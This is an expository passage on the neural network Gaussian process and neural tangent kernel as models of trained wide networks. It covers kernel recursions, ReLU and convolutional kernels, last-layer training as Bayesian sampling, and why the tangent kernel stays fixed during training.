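# The neural network Gaussian process and the neural tangent kernel as models of trained networks

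## Wide networks, kernels and Gaussian processes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The parameters are arranged in layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width. Infinitely wide networks are much easier to analyse than networks of ordinary width, because their behaviour follows exactly from a kernel, a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. Most common network designs have two such kernels. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel describes the network before training, and also the result of exact Bayesian inference with the untrained network as the prior. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes what happens when gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every layer. Real networks are finite, and people train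 them in ways that neither theory fully covers, so experiments are needed to determine how well either kernel describes them.

The older idea goes back to Radford Neal, who showed in 1994 that a network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, as its width goes to infinity. Christopher Williams worked out the kernel for two particular nonlinearities in 1997. The result then received little attention for years, which Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, guesses was due to the "AI winter" and the field's preference for other methods. Two concurrent papers at the same 2018 conference extended it to deep networks. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, took the layers to infinite width one after another, while Alexander Matthews and colleagues let all of them grow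 together. Also in 2018, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the NTK, which extended the theory from untrained networks to training.

### Networks and training

In a feed-forward network each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, write the fully connected version as a recursion. If one layer holds the numbers z₁, …, zₙ, then unit i of the next layer holds

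zᵢ(next) = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ).

The W's are weights, the b's are biases, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent or ReLU, max(0, z). Without φ, the whole network would be a linear function. The first layer takes the input x (for an image, the pixel values) and the last gives the output f(x). The layers in between are called hidden layers.

Before training, the program draws every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width of the layer feeding in, and every bias from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². Two runs with different random seeds therefore start from different functions. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights, however, changes the parameters but not the function. This redundancy is one reason to describe a network by the function it computes rather than by its weights, which both kernels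 allow.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits. For m examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the squared-error loss is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², up to a constant factor. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces each parameter θ by θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step usually estimates the derivatives from a small random batch of examples, which makes the descent noisy. Many practitioners also use weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss and so pulls the weights towards zero.

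### Kernel regression and Gaussian processes

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) whose matrix of values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. A standard example is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when x = x′ and falls towards 0 as the distance between x and x′ grows.

Kernel regression uses such a function to predict new values from old ones. In the form that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, call kernel ridge regression, the prediction is the function f that minimises

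(1/m) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

Here ‖f‖ is a norm that comes with the kernel and grows as f gets rougher. The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but the minimiser is always a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ) centred on the training inputs. Any part of f orthogonal to those functions leaves the fit to the data untouched and only adds to the norm, so the best f has no such part. Solving for the weights gives

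f(x) = k(x, X) (k(X, X) + mλI)⁻¹ y,

where k(X, X) is the m-by-m matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x, X) is the row of similarities between x and each of them, y is the column of targets and I is the identity matrix. The term mλI adds a constant to the diagonal, hence the name diagonal regulariser. As λ shrinks to zero the fit becomes exact, and the formula picks out the function of smallest norm that passes through every data point (assuming the matrix has an inverse).

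For example, suppose there is one training point, with target 1 and similarity 1 to itself. With no regulariser, the prediction is 1 at that point and 0.5 at an input whose similarity to it is 0.5. Adding 1 to the diagonal of the kernel matrix halves both predictions.

Gaussian processes lead to the same formula from probability theory. A random function is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two things fix the process completely: its mean at each input, taken here as zero, and the covariance of its values at each pair of inputs, which is a kernel k(x, x′). For Bayesian regression, this distribution serves as the prior, and each observed target is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The unknown value f(x) and the m noisy targets are then jointly Gaussian. The targets have covariance matrix k(X, X)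 + σ²I among themselves and covariance k(x, X) with f(x). The textbook rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives a posterior that is again a Gaussian process, with

mean(x) = k(x, X) (k(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

cov(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, X) (k(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x′).

The posterior mean equals the kernel regression prediction when mλ = σ². Kanagawa and colleagues credit this equivalence to George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1970. The constant added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix acts as a roughness penalty in kernel regression and as a noise variance in the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process also gives a posterior covariance, which depends on the training inputs but not on their targets y. In the one-point example without noise, the posterior variance is 0 at the training point and 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 at the half-similar input, if both inputs have prior variance 1.

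Kernel methods are hard to use on large datasets because the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of training examples, and the computation needed to solve a linear system with it grows with the cube. For 50,000 images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

### One over the square root of width

The variance σ_w²/n in the random draw keeps the network's initial outputs from growing with its width n. In a network with one hidden layer and no output bias, the output is the sum of n terms wⱼφ(zⱼ), which are independent because each hidden unit has its own weights. If every output weight had variance 1, the variance of the sum would grow in proportion to n, and a network with 10,000 hidden units would start with outputs typically a hundred times larger than those of a network with one. Giving each weight a variance of σ_w²/n, and so a typical size of σ_w/√n, cancels that growth. Dividing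 by n instead of √n would make the initial outputs vanish in the limit.

With the square-root scaling, the central limit theorem applies. As n grows, the sum's values at several inputs tend to a joint Gaussian, so the random network becomes a Gaussian process in the limit. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a recursion for the NNGP kernel K. Halverson points out that the argument also applies to convolutional networks, with channels in place of units, and to attention networks, with attention heads in place of units, because it requires only a sum of many independent and similar terms.

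The standard parameterisation, the usual one in practice, includes the scale factor σ_w/√n in the random draw, as above. In the NTK parameterisation, the program draws each weight ω from a Gaussian of variance 1 and multiplies it by σ_w/√n whenever it evaluates the layer. Both give the same distribution of functions before training, since W = (σ_w/√n)ω, but gradient descent then updates the weights differently. The derivative of the loss with respect to ω is σ_w/√n times the derivative with respect to W, and converting the change in ω back into a change in W multiplies by the same factor again. A step with learning rate η in the NTK parameterisation is therefore a step with learning rate ησ_w²/n for those weights in the standard one.

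Choosing a parameterisation amounts to choosing a width-dependent learning rate for each layer. In *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) show that in the standard parameterisation the largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to one over the width, and the tangent kernel diverges as the width goes to infinity. The NTK parameterisation keeps the kernel finite but is less realistic, because the relative widths of the layers no longer affect training, and weights and biases learn at different relative speeds from those in an ordinary network. They instead write each width as a baseline width times a common factor and send only the common factor to infinity, which keeps the kernel finite and still dependent on the baseline widths. On CIFAR-10 images, this kernel gave errors extremely close to those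 of the NTK version, so the distinction seems minor for accuracy alone at infinite width.

The choice of parameterisation can matter more at finite width, partly because of weight decay. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with both kernels under many training recipes, and found that weight decay helped networks in the NTK parameterisation considerably more than those in the standard one. For a layer of width n, a penalty on the squared NTK parameters ω² is equivalent to a penalty about n times as strong on the squared standard weights W², so its effect is greatest in wide layers.

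### Images, architectures and labels

Much of the experimental evidence comes from classifying small images:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.
- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- Fashion-MNIST has the same format and size as MNIST, with pictures of clothing in place of digits.

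The three recurring architectures are the fully connected network (FCN) and two convolutional networks, CNN-VEC and CNN-GAP. An FCN treats the image as a flat list of pixels, so it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would not systematically affect its results. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a new image-shaped grid, called a channel, and the number of channels is the width of the layer. CNN-VEC and CNN-GAP differ in how they turn the final grids into outputs. CNN-VEC flattens them into one long vector and gives every position its own output weights. CNN-GAP (for "global average pooling") first averages each channel over all positions, so moving an object within the picture changes the output very little. In the 2020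 comparison, Lee and colleagues mostly used FCNs with three layers of 2,048 units and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels, all with ReLU.

The averaging step greatly increases the computation needed for the infinite version. The output kernel for CNN-GAP depends on the covariance between every position in one image and every position in the other, while Bahri and colleagues show that the kernel for CNN-VEC depends only on the covariance between matching positions. For all of CIFAR-10, the CNN-GAP covariances form a matrix of about 60 million by 60 million entries, which took Lee and colleagues around 1,200 GPU hours to compute.

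The regression formulas above hold for squared error, but practitioners usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss on predicted class probabilities that has no such closed-form solution. Researchers therefore treat classification as regression on numerical labels. With ten classes, the network has ten outputs, and the target is 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others. These targets sum to zero, which suits a prior with mean zero. The regression formula applies to each output separately with the same kernel, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

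Lee and colleagues conceded in 2017 that treating classification as regression is "less principled" than using a proper classification loss, but relied on earlier findings that it works well anyway. The 2020 comparison tested squared error against cross-entropy on finite networks. Lee and colleagues describe the advantage of cross-entropy there as small and consistent, but their results are mixed. Switching to cross-entropy raised the plain FCN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.8% to 55.0%, while the best CNN-VEC trained without augmented data did better with squared error, at 77.5% against 74.1%. Accuracies from squared-error experiments are therefore a fair basis for comparing networks with kernels, but a rougher guide to the accuracy a practitioner would get.

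### Which kernel, when, and how closely

A practitioner trains one finite network from one random initialization. For the infinitely wide version of that network, two forms of kernel regression give exact predictions, one using the NNGP kernel K and the other using the tangent kernel Θ. Which of these predictions does the trained finite network resemble, at what stage of training, and how closely?

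In early experiments, Lee and colleagues trained all the layers of their fully connected networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, without any Bayesian inference. Yet the accuracy of the best networks approached that of the NNGP as width increased. They took this as a hint that stochastic gradient descent might perform something like Bayesian inference. Jacot and colleagues then showed that gradient descent on all layers has its own wide-network limit, with a different kernel. Accuracy is weak evidence for choosing between the two limits, since two quite different functions can classify the same share of test images correctly. It is more informative to compare the predictions themselves, or to measure whether a network's tangent kernel stays fixed during training.

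Another possibility is that neither kernel describes trained networks well. In the infinite-width NTK limit, the hidden layers barely move from their random starting point, so the network learns no new internal representation of its inputs. Halverson objects that "this cannot be the crux of deep learning". If that is right, both kernels are least accurate for the networks people care about most.

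## The NNGP kernel: the untrained network and its Bayesian posterior

The NNGP kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between an infinitely wide random network's outputs at inputs x and x′. To compute it, we start at the input and calculate the covariance of each layer's pre-activations in turn. The pre-activations z are the layer's values before it applies the nonlinearity φ.

### From one layer to the next

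Suppose the input x has d components. Unit i of the first hidden layer holds

zᵢ(x) = bᵢ + Σₖ Wᵢₖ xₖ,

where each weight has variance σ_w²/d and each bias has variance σ_b². For a fixed x this is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its covariance at two inputs is

K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d.

Every unit has its own weights and bias, so the units are independent copies of one Gaussian process.

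In the second layer, unit i holds bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)), where the sum runs over the n units of the first layer. The terms of this sum are not Gaussian, because each is a weight times a nonlinear function of a Gaussian. They are independent and identically distributed, however, so the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as n grows, jointly at any finite set of inputs. To get the covariance, multiply the sum at x by the sum at x′ and take the expectation. Products of two different weights average to zero. That leaves n equal terms, each σ_w²/n times the expected product of one hidden unit's activations, and the factor n cancels:

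K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)].

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_prev(x, x) and K_prev(x′, x′), and covariance K_prev(x, x′). These three values are therefore enough to compute the next layer's kernel at (x, x′).

Two units in the second layer use the same hidden activations, but their separate weights give them zero covariance. Since they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. The second layer again consists of independent copies of one Gaussian process. The same argument applies to each later layer, including the output, so the ten class outputs of an infinitely wide image classifier are independent before training.

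Lee and colleagues gave a second derivation in 2017 that makes the role of width clearer. Because the weights are Gaussian, a layer of any width is exactly Gaussian once the activations below it are known. Its covariance contains the average of φ(zⱼ(x))φ(zⱼ(x′)) over the n units below, instead of the expectation. This average varies between random draws, with variance proportional to 1/n. A finite random network is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with slightly different kernels, which converge to a single kernel as the width grows. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare this to the thermodynamic limit, where fluctuations vanish and a few large-scale quantities describe the whole system.

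### The ReLU kernel and a two-point example

For ReLU, the expectation has a closed form, which Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul derived in 2009. Define an angle θ by

cos θ = K_prev(x, x′) / √(K_prev(x, x) K_prev(x′, x′)).

Then

K_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(K_prev(x, x) K_prev(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

In the first step of a network without biases, θ is the angle between the two inputs. When x = x′, the angle is zero and the last bracket equals π, so the expectation is half the variance of the pre-activation, because ReLU discards the negative half of a symmetric distribution. A weight variance of σ_w² = 2 cancels this factor of one half, so without biases K(x, x) stays the same from layer to layer.

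For a small example, take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and σ_w² = 2. It has two training inputs, at angles of 0 and 90 degrees in a plane, each with squared norm d. In the hidden layer,

K₁(x, x) = 2 · d/d = 2 and K₁(x, x′) = 2 · 0/d = 0.

At the output, the square root equals 2 and the factor σ_w²/2π equals 1/π, which gives

K(x, x′) = (2/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

For an input paired with itself, the kernel is (2/π)(0 + π) = 2. For the two inputs at right angles, the kernel is (2/π)(1 + 0) = 2/π ≈ 0.637. The kernel matrix K(X, X) therefore has the rows (2, 0.637) and (0.637, 2).

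A direct calculation confirms the off-diagonal entry. The two inputs are orthogonal, so a hidden unit's pre-activations at them are independent, each with variance 2. The mean of ReLU applied to such a variable is 1/√π, so the expected product is 1/π, and multiplying by σ_w² = 2 gives 0.637. The outputs still have a correlation of 0.637/2 ≈ 0.318 because ReLU activations are never negative.

A second hidden layer would raise that correlation to about 0.494. With ReLU, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 as layers are added, so inputs eventually become indistinguishable under the kernel. With the hyperbolic tangent, added layers make different inputs more alike if the bias variance dominates, and similar inputs less alike if the weight variance dominates. Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP classified images best near the boundary between these two regimes, where information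 about the inputs survives through the most layers.

### Widening all the layers together

The layer-by-layer argument has a gap. It takes the first layer to infinite width before the second, so the second layer always receives exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network all the layers have finite width, so those inputs are only approximately Gaussian. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) points out that how quickly one layer becomes Gaussian could in principle affect the distribution of the next.

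They proved that the same recursion holds for fully connected networks of any fixed depth when all the hidden layers grow at once, even at different rates. At finite width, the terms in a unit's sum are not independent, since they all depend on the layer below, but swapping two hidden units does not change the terms' joint distribution. This symmetry is enough to apply a 1958 version of the central limit theorem.

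The theorem requires a continuous nonlinearity that grows no faster than a straight line, meaning |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m. ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent and most other common choices satisfy this. Some restriction is necessary because some nonlinearities turn a Gaussian variable into one with no mean, and then the central limit theorem fails.

A limit theorem does not specify how wide a finite network must be for the Gaussian process to approximate it well. Matthews and colleagues therefore compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process, using the outputs at ten four-dimensional inputs. The difference between the two distributions shrank as the networks became wider, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. Deeper networks therefore need to be wider for a good match.

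### Untrained networks and exact Bayesian inference

K most directly describes untrained networks. In the two-point example, the output at each training input has variance 2 across many random seeds, and the two outputs have correlation 0.318. This distribution does not depend on the targets.

K also gives the result of exact Bayesian inference when the prior puts an independent Gaussian on every weight and bias, with the same variances as the random initialisation. The probability of the observed targets depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs, so one can condition the distribution over functions directly, without handling the weights. In the infinite-width limit the prior over functions is a Gaussian process, so the posterior mean and covariance follow from the standard formulas for Gaussian process regression, with K as the kernel.

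This step assumes that if the prior converges to a Gaussian process, the posterior converges to that process's posterior. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* proved this in 2020. The calculation uses only linear algebra and involves no training. Sampling experiments have to test whether finite Bayesian networks come close to the ideal it describes.

### Training only the last layer

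K appears again when gradient descent trains the output weights and leaves the hidden layers at their random initial values. At infinite width, the distribution of trained networks across random seeds is exactly the NNGP posterior, even though the training doesn't use Bayes' rule. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives this from the equations of gradient descent.

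To see why, let ψ(x) be the vector of last-hidden-layer activations, each multiplied by σ_w/√n. Without an output bias, the network is f(x) = w · ψ(x), where the output weights w start as independent Gaussians of variance 1. The hidden layers stay fixed, so training is ordinary linear regression on the random features ψ(x). As n grows, ψ(x) · ψ(x′) tends to K(x, x′).

1. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w is a weighted sum of the vectors ψ(xᵢ) for the training inputs xᵢ. Training therefore only adds multiples of these vectors to w, and the trained function has the form f₀(x) + K(x, X)a, where f₀ is the untrained network and a is a list of coefficients.
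2. If training continues until the network fits every target, then K(X, X)a = y − f₀(X). Solving for a gives f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).
3. Across random seeds, f₀ has mean zero. The mean of the trained networks is therefore K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, the NNGP posterior mean for targets without noise.
4. The random part of f(x) is f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X), the error made when predicting f₀(x) from its values at the training inputs. Its covariance is K(x, x′) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹K(X, x′), the NNGP posterior covariance.

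The trained function is a linear transformation of the Gaussian process f₀, so it is also Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine its distribution. Each training run starts with a function drawn from the prior and fits it to the data, which produces one exact sample from the posterior. Alexander Matthews and colleagues had proposed this sampling method, which they called "sample-then-optimize".

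The covariance in step 4 has this simple form because K is both the covariance of the untrained outputs and the kernel that determines how fitting one input changes the prediction at another. When gradient descent trains all the layers, a different kernel determines these changes, so the terms no longer cancel and the trained networks are generally not posterior samples. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes last-layer training as "that one place" where gradient descent equals exact Bayesian inference.

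A trained network is one sample from the posterior, so its predictions differ from the posterior mean by an amount that depends on its seed. Averaging the predictions of many networks estimates the mean, and their spread estimates the posterior variance.

If training stops early, the distribution lies between the prior and the posterior. For learning rate η and training time t, Lee and colleagues obtain

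mean(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtK(X, X))) y,

variance(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−2ηtK(X, X))) K(X, x).

At t = 0 the exponentials equal the identity matrix, which leaves the prior. As t grows they vanish, which leaves the posterior.

The equivalence holds only if the learning rate of each output weight and bias is proportional to its initial variance. The NTK parameterisation ensures this automatically, but in the standard parameterisation a single learning rate for all parameters gives an output bias far too little influence in a wide network. The derivation also assumes noiseless targets. To account for noise of variance σ², one adds fresh noise of that variance to each target and penalises the output weights for moving away from their starting values. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* relies on a noisy, regularised version of the equivalence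 to choose which experiment to run next.

### Hidden features that do not adapt

At infinite width, Bayesian inference over every layer gives the same distribution of functions as gradient descent on the last layer alone, even though Bayesian inference lets the data influence the hidden weights and last-layer training does not.

The posterior keeps the prior's kernel because the kernel is no longer random at infinite width. If we fix the hidden weights and average over the output weights, the probability of the data depends on the hidden weights only through the average ψ(x) · ψ(x′). At infinite width, practically every random draw of the hidden weights gives this average the same value, K(x, x′), so the data can't favor one set of hidden features over another. In an image classifier, for example, the similarity between any two pictures is fixed before any labels are used.

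Matthews and colleagues cite David MacKay's remark that a one-hidden-layer network loses its ability to learn hidden features in the Gaussian process limit, and their theorem extends the concern to deep networks. A user can still tune the depth and the two variances to the data, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that these few settings could replace learned features. But in their 2017 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues saw no clear performance advantage from representation learning in fully connected networks. Fixed features restrict what a network can do, but they need not reduce accuracy on every task and architecture.

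Increasing width produces a fixed kernel only if the weights are independent with finite variance and every hidden layer becomes wide. Matthews and colleagues list narrow intermediate layers, dependent weights and activations with infinite variance as ways to avoid the Gaussian limit. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) analyzes a case in which the kernel stays random even at infinite width. The posterior is then a mixture of Gaussians, and the data change the probability distribution over kernels.

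### Convolutional networks and the loss of weight sharing

In a convolutional network, a channel's pre-activation at one position is a sum over all the channels in the layer below and over the positions the filter covers. With infinitely many channels, the central limit theorem applies as before. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) derived the resulting kernels in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, and Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018) did so at about the same time in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*. The second paper also covers residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

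The kernel now needs a position in each image. For position α in image x and position α′ in image x′, with a filter that covers m positions, the recursion is

K_next(x, α; x′, α′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/m) Σ_β E[φ(u_{α+β}) φ(v_{α′+β})].

Here u and v are the pre-activations of one channel in the layer below, for x and x′, and β runs over the positions in the filter. The positions in both images shift by the same β because products of two different filter weights average to zero. So if α = α′, every term on the right also involves the same position in both images.

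The output layer determines whether the other pairs of positions matter. Let C(α, α′) be the expected product of final hidden activations at α in x and α′ in x′, and let P be the number of positions. Novak and colleagues obtain

CNN-VEC: K(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/P) Σ_α C(α, α),

CNN-GAP: K(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/P²) Σ_α Σ_α′ C(α, α′).

CNN-VEC has separate output weights for each position, so products across different positions average to zero. Its kernel therefore needs only matching positions in the two images, at the output and in every layer below. According to Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, computing it for a pair of images takes about as much computation as running the original network with one filter per layer. Their printed ReLU formula has 1/π where 1/(2π) is correct. For CNN-GAP, Novak and colleagues avoided the full calculation by averaging the products of activations over M random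 networks with n channels each. The variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/(Mn).

These formulas imply that weight sharing, the use of one filter at every position, does not affect the CNN-VEC kernel. A locally connected network has the same connections as a convolutional network but separate weights and biases at each position. This makes the pre-activations at different positions independent, which changes C(α, α′) for different positions but not C(α, α). The CNN-VEC kernel contains only C(α, α), so it stays the same. At infinite width, the two networks therefore have the same distribution before training, the same Bayesian posterior and the same result from last-layer training.

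Two-pixel images are enough to show this. Let image A be (1, 0) and image B be (0, 1), so B is A with its bright pixel moved one place. The network has a one-pixel filter, one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and σ_w² = 2. Activations have a mean square of 1 at a bright pixel and are 0 at a dark pixel. With separate weights at each pixel, the activations at the two bright pixels are independent, so their expected product is 1/π, as it was for the inputs at right angles.

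| Network | K(A, A) | K(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-VEC, shared or separate weights | 1 | 0 |
| CNN-GAP, shared weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Averaging over positions, separate weights | 0.5 | 0.16 |

CNN-VEC treats the moved pixel as unrelated to the original, even though the same filter processes both. The two images are equivalent only when the network combines shared weights with averaging.

Novak and colleagues trained eight-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. Without averaging, weight sharing considerably improved the accuracy of these finite networks, while the corresponding infinite networks performed identically with or without it. The best trained CNN-VEC networks also beat the best CNN-VEC kernel, but this advantage depended on combining ReLU with a large learning rate. With a small learning rate, trained networks that fitted all the training images did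 no better than the kernel. Novak and colleagues conjecture that weight sharing accounts for part of the trained networks' advantage. They did not test finite Bayesian networks, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of finite width from that of gradient descent.

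## The NTK: gradient descent on every layer

When gradient descent trains every layer, a step that corrects the output at one input also changes the outputs at other inputs, because all the outputs depend on the same parameters. The tangent kernel measures this effect for each pair of inputs. The chain rule defines the kernel for a network of any width. Large width matters because it makes the kernel predictable before training and nearly constant during it.

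### From the chain rule to a kernel

Suppose the output at a training input x′ is too low by an amount e. With the loss ½(f(x′) − y′)², a gradient step with learning rate η adds ηe∇f(x′) to the parameters, where ∇f(x′) lists the derivatives of the output at x′ with respect to every parameter. If the step is small, the output at another input x changes by

ηe ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The empirical tangent kernel is the inner product Θ̂(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). It is large when changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction.

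With m training examples and the loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², these effects add up. If the steps are small enough to treat training time t as continuous (a simplification known as gradient flow), then

df_t(x)/dt = η Σᵢ Θ̂_t(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)).

The outputs change at a rate given by the kernel times the errors. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) point out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that describing training this way helps because the loss is a convex function of the outputs, although it is a non-convex function of the parameters. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs stays above some positive number, the training error must fall to zero.

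At finite width, this equation is hard to solve. The gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel starts from a random value and changes at every step. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is deterministic at initialization and stays constant during training.

### The recursion for Θ

The limit Θ of the empirical kernel at initialisation follows from a layer-by-layer calculation like the one for K. In the NTK parameterisation, a network with n units in its last hidden layer has the output

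f(x) = σ_b β + (σ_w/√n) Σⱼ ωⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)),

where β and the ω's start as independent Gaussians of variance 1. The parameters fall into two groups, and each group contributes one part of the inner product.

1. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are (σ_w/√n)φ(zⱼ(x)), and the derivative with respect to β is σ_b. Their products sum to σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(x))φ(zⱼ(x′)), which tends to K(x, x′).
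2. The parameters of the earlier layers affect the output only through the pre-activations zⱼ. By the chain rule, their derivatives are (σ_w/√n) Σⱼ ωⱼ φ′(zⱼ(x)) ∇zⱼ(x). When we multiply two such sums, the products that involve two different hidden units vanish in the limit. For a single unit, ∇zⱼ(x) · ∇zⱼ(x′) tends to the tangent kernel of the layer below, and ωⱼ² averages to 1.

Adding the two parts gives

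Θ_next(x, x′) = K_next(x, x′) + σ_w² Θ_prev(x, x′) E[φ′(u) φ′(v)],

with Θ₁ = K₁ for the first layer. Here u and v are the same Gaussian pair as in the recursion for K. So Θ is K, the kernel for training the last layer alone, plus a term from training the earlier layers. Arora, Du and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write the recursion out as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is that layer's K multiplied by the derivative factors of all the layers above it.

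For ReLU, φ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is the probability that a unit is active for both inputs. This equals (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle defined by K_prev.

In the two-point example, where σ_w² = 2 and the inputs are at right angles, Θ₁ equals K₁, with 2 on the diagonal and 0 off it. A unit is active for one given input with probability 1/2 and for both inputs with probability 1/4, so

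Θ(x, x) = 2 + 2 · 2 · ½ = 4,

Θ(x, x′) = 0.637 + 2 · 0 · ¼ = 0.637.

Training the hidden layer doubles the diagonal entries and leaves the off-diagonal entry unchanged. If the output at one input is too low by 1, a small step on that example raises it by 4η and raises the output at the other input by 0.637η. When only the last layer is trained, the increases are 2η and 0.637η.

The hidden layers' share of Θ(x, x) grows with depth. In a bias-free ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, each layer of weights adds 2 to Θ(x, x). With ten layers of weights, Θ(x, x) is 20, and the last layer contributes a tenth of it.

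### Why the kernel freezes

Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why the kernel stays constant using a small network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx).

The a's and w's start with a typical size of 1. The derivative of the output with respect to any one of them contains the factor 1/√n, so gradient descent moves each weight by a total of order 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, each weight changes by roughly 0.01.

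These small changes still add up to a substantial change in the output. Each one contributes its size times the derivative, about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. There are 20,000 weights, and gradient descent moves each of them in the direction that reduces the error, so the total is of order 1. The kernel reacts differently because it is an average over the hidden units:

Θ̂(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢx)φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx)φ′(wᵢx′) xx′].

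If every term in an average changes by about 1%, the average changes by about 1% at most. As n grows, the kernel's change goes to zero, but the output still reaches its target.

Jacot and colleagues proved the same for deep networks. Each hidden activation changes by a vanishing amount, but together the changes are large enough for the lower layers to learn, in the sense that their weights help reduce the error. The similarity between the network's gradients for any two inputs stays fixed.

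Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that how far the weights move depends on how one measures the movement. They are objecting to a common explanation of the frozen kernel, that the weights barely move. If n weights each move by 1/√n, the squared distance travelled is n · (1/n) = 1, whatever the width. The distance cannot vanish, because it must be at least the required change in output divided by the largest gradient norm along the path.

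In their account, the kernel stays nearly constant because the output becomes closer to linear in the parameters as the network widens. A network's tangent kernel is exactly constant only if the output is a linear function of the parameters, so the second derivatives determine how far the kernel can change. If only the hidden weights of the small network are trained, the second derivative with respect to two different weights is zero, and the second derivative with respect to a single weight wᵢ is aᵢφ″(wᵢx)x²/√n. The curvature in any direction is therefore of order 1/√n, and moving the weights a distance of order 1 makes the output deviate from its linear approximation by an amount of the same order.

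This explanation predicts that the kernels of some wide networks will change during training, and Liu and colleagues show that they do. If the network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, the slope of that function changes as the output changes, so the kernel changes too, at any width. Inserting one narrow layer generally has the same effect. In both cases the individual weights may still move very little.

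Liu and colleagues also construct wide networks with nonlinear outputs. The kernels of these networks change substantially during training, but gradient descent still provably fits the data. Fitting the data requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay positive, but the kernel itself can change. Reaching zero training error is therefore not evidence that a network's kernel stayed fixed.

### The linearised network and its solution

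If the kernel is constant, we can replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

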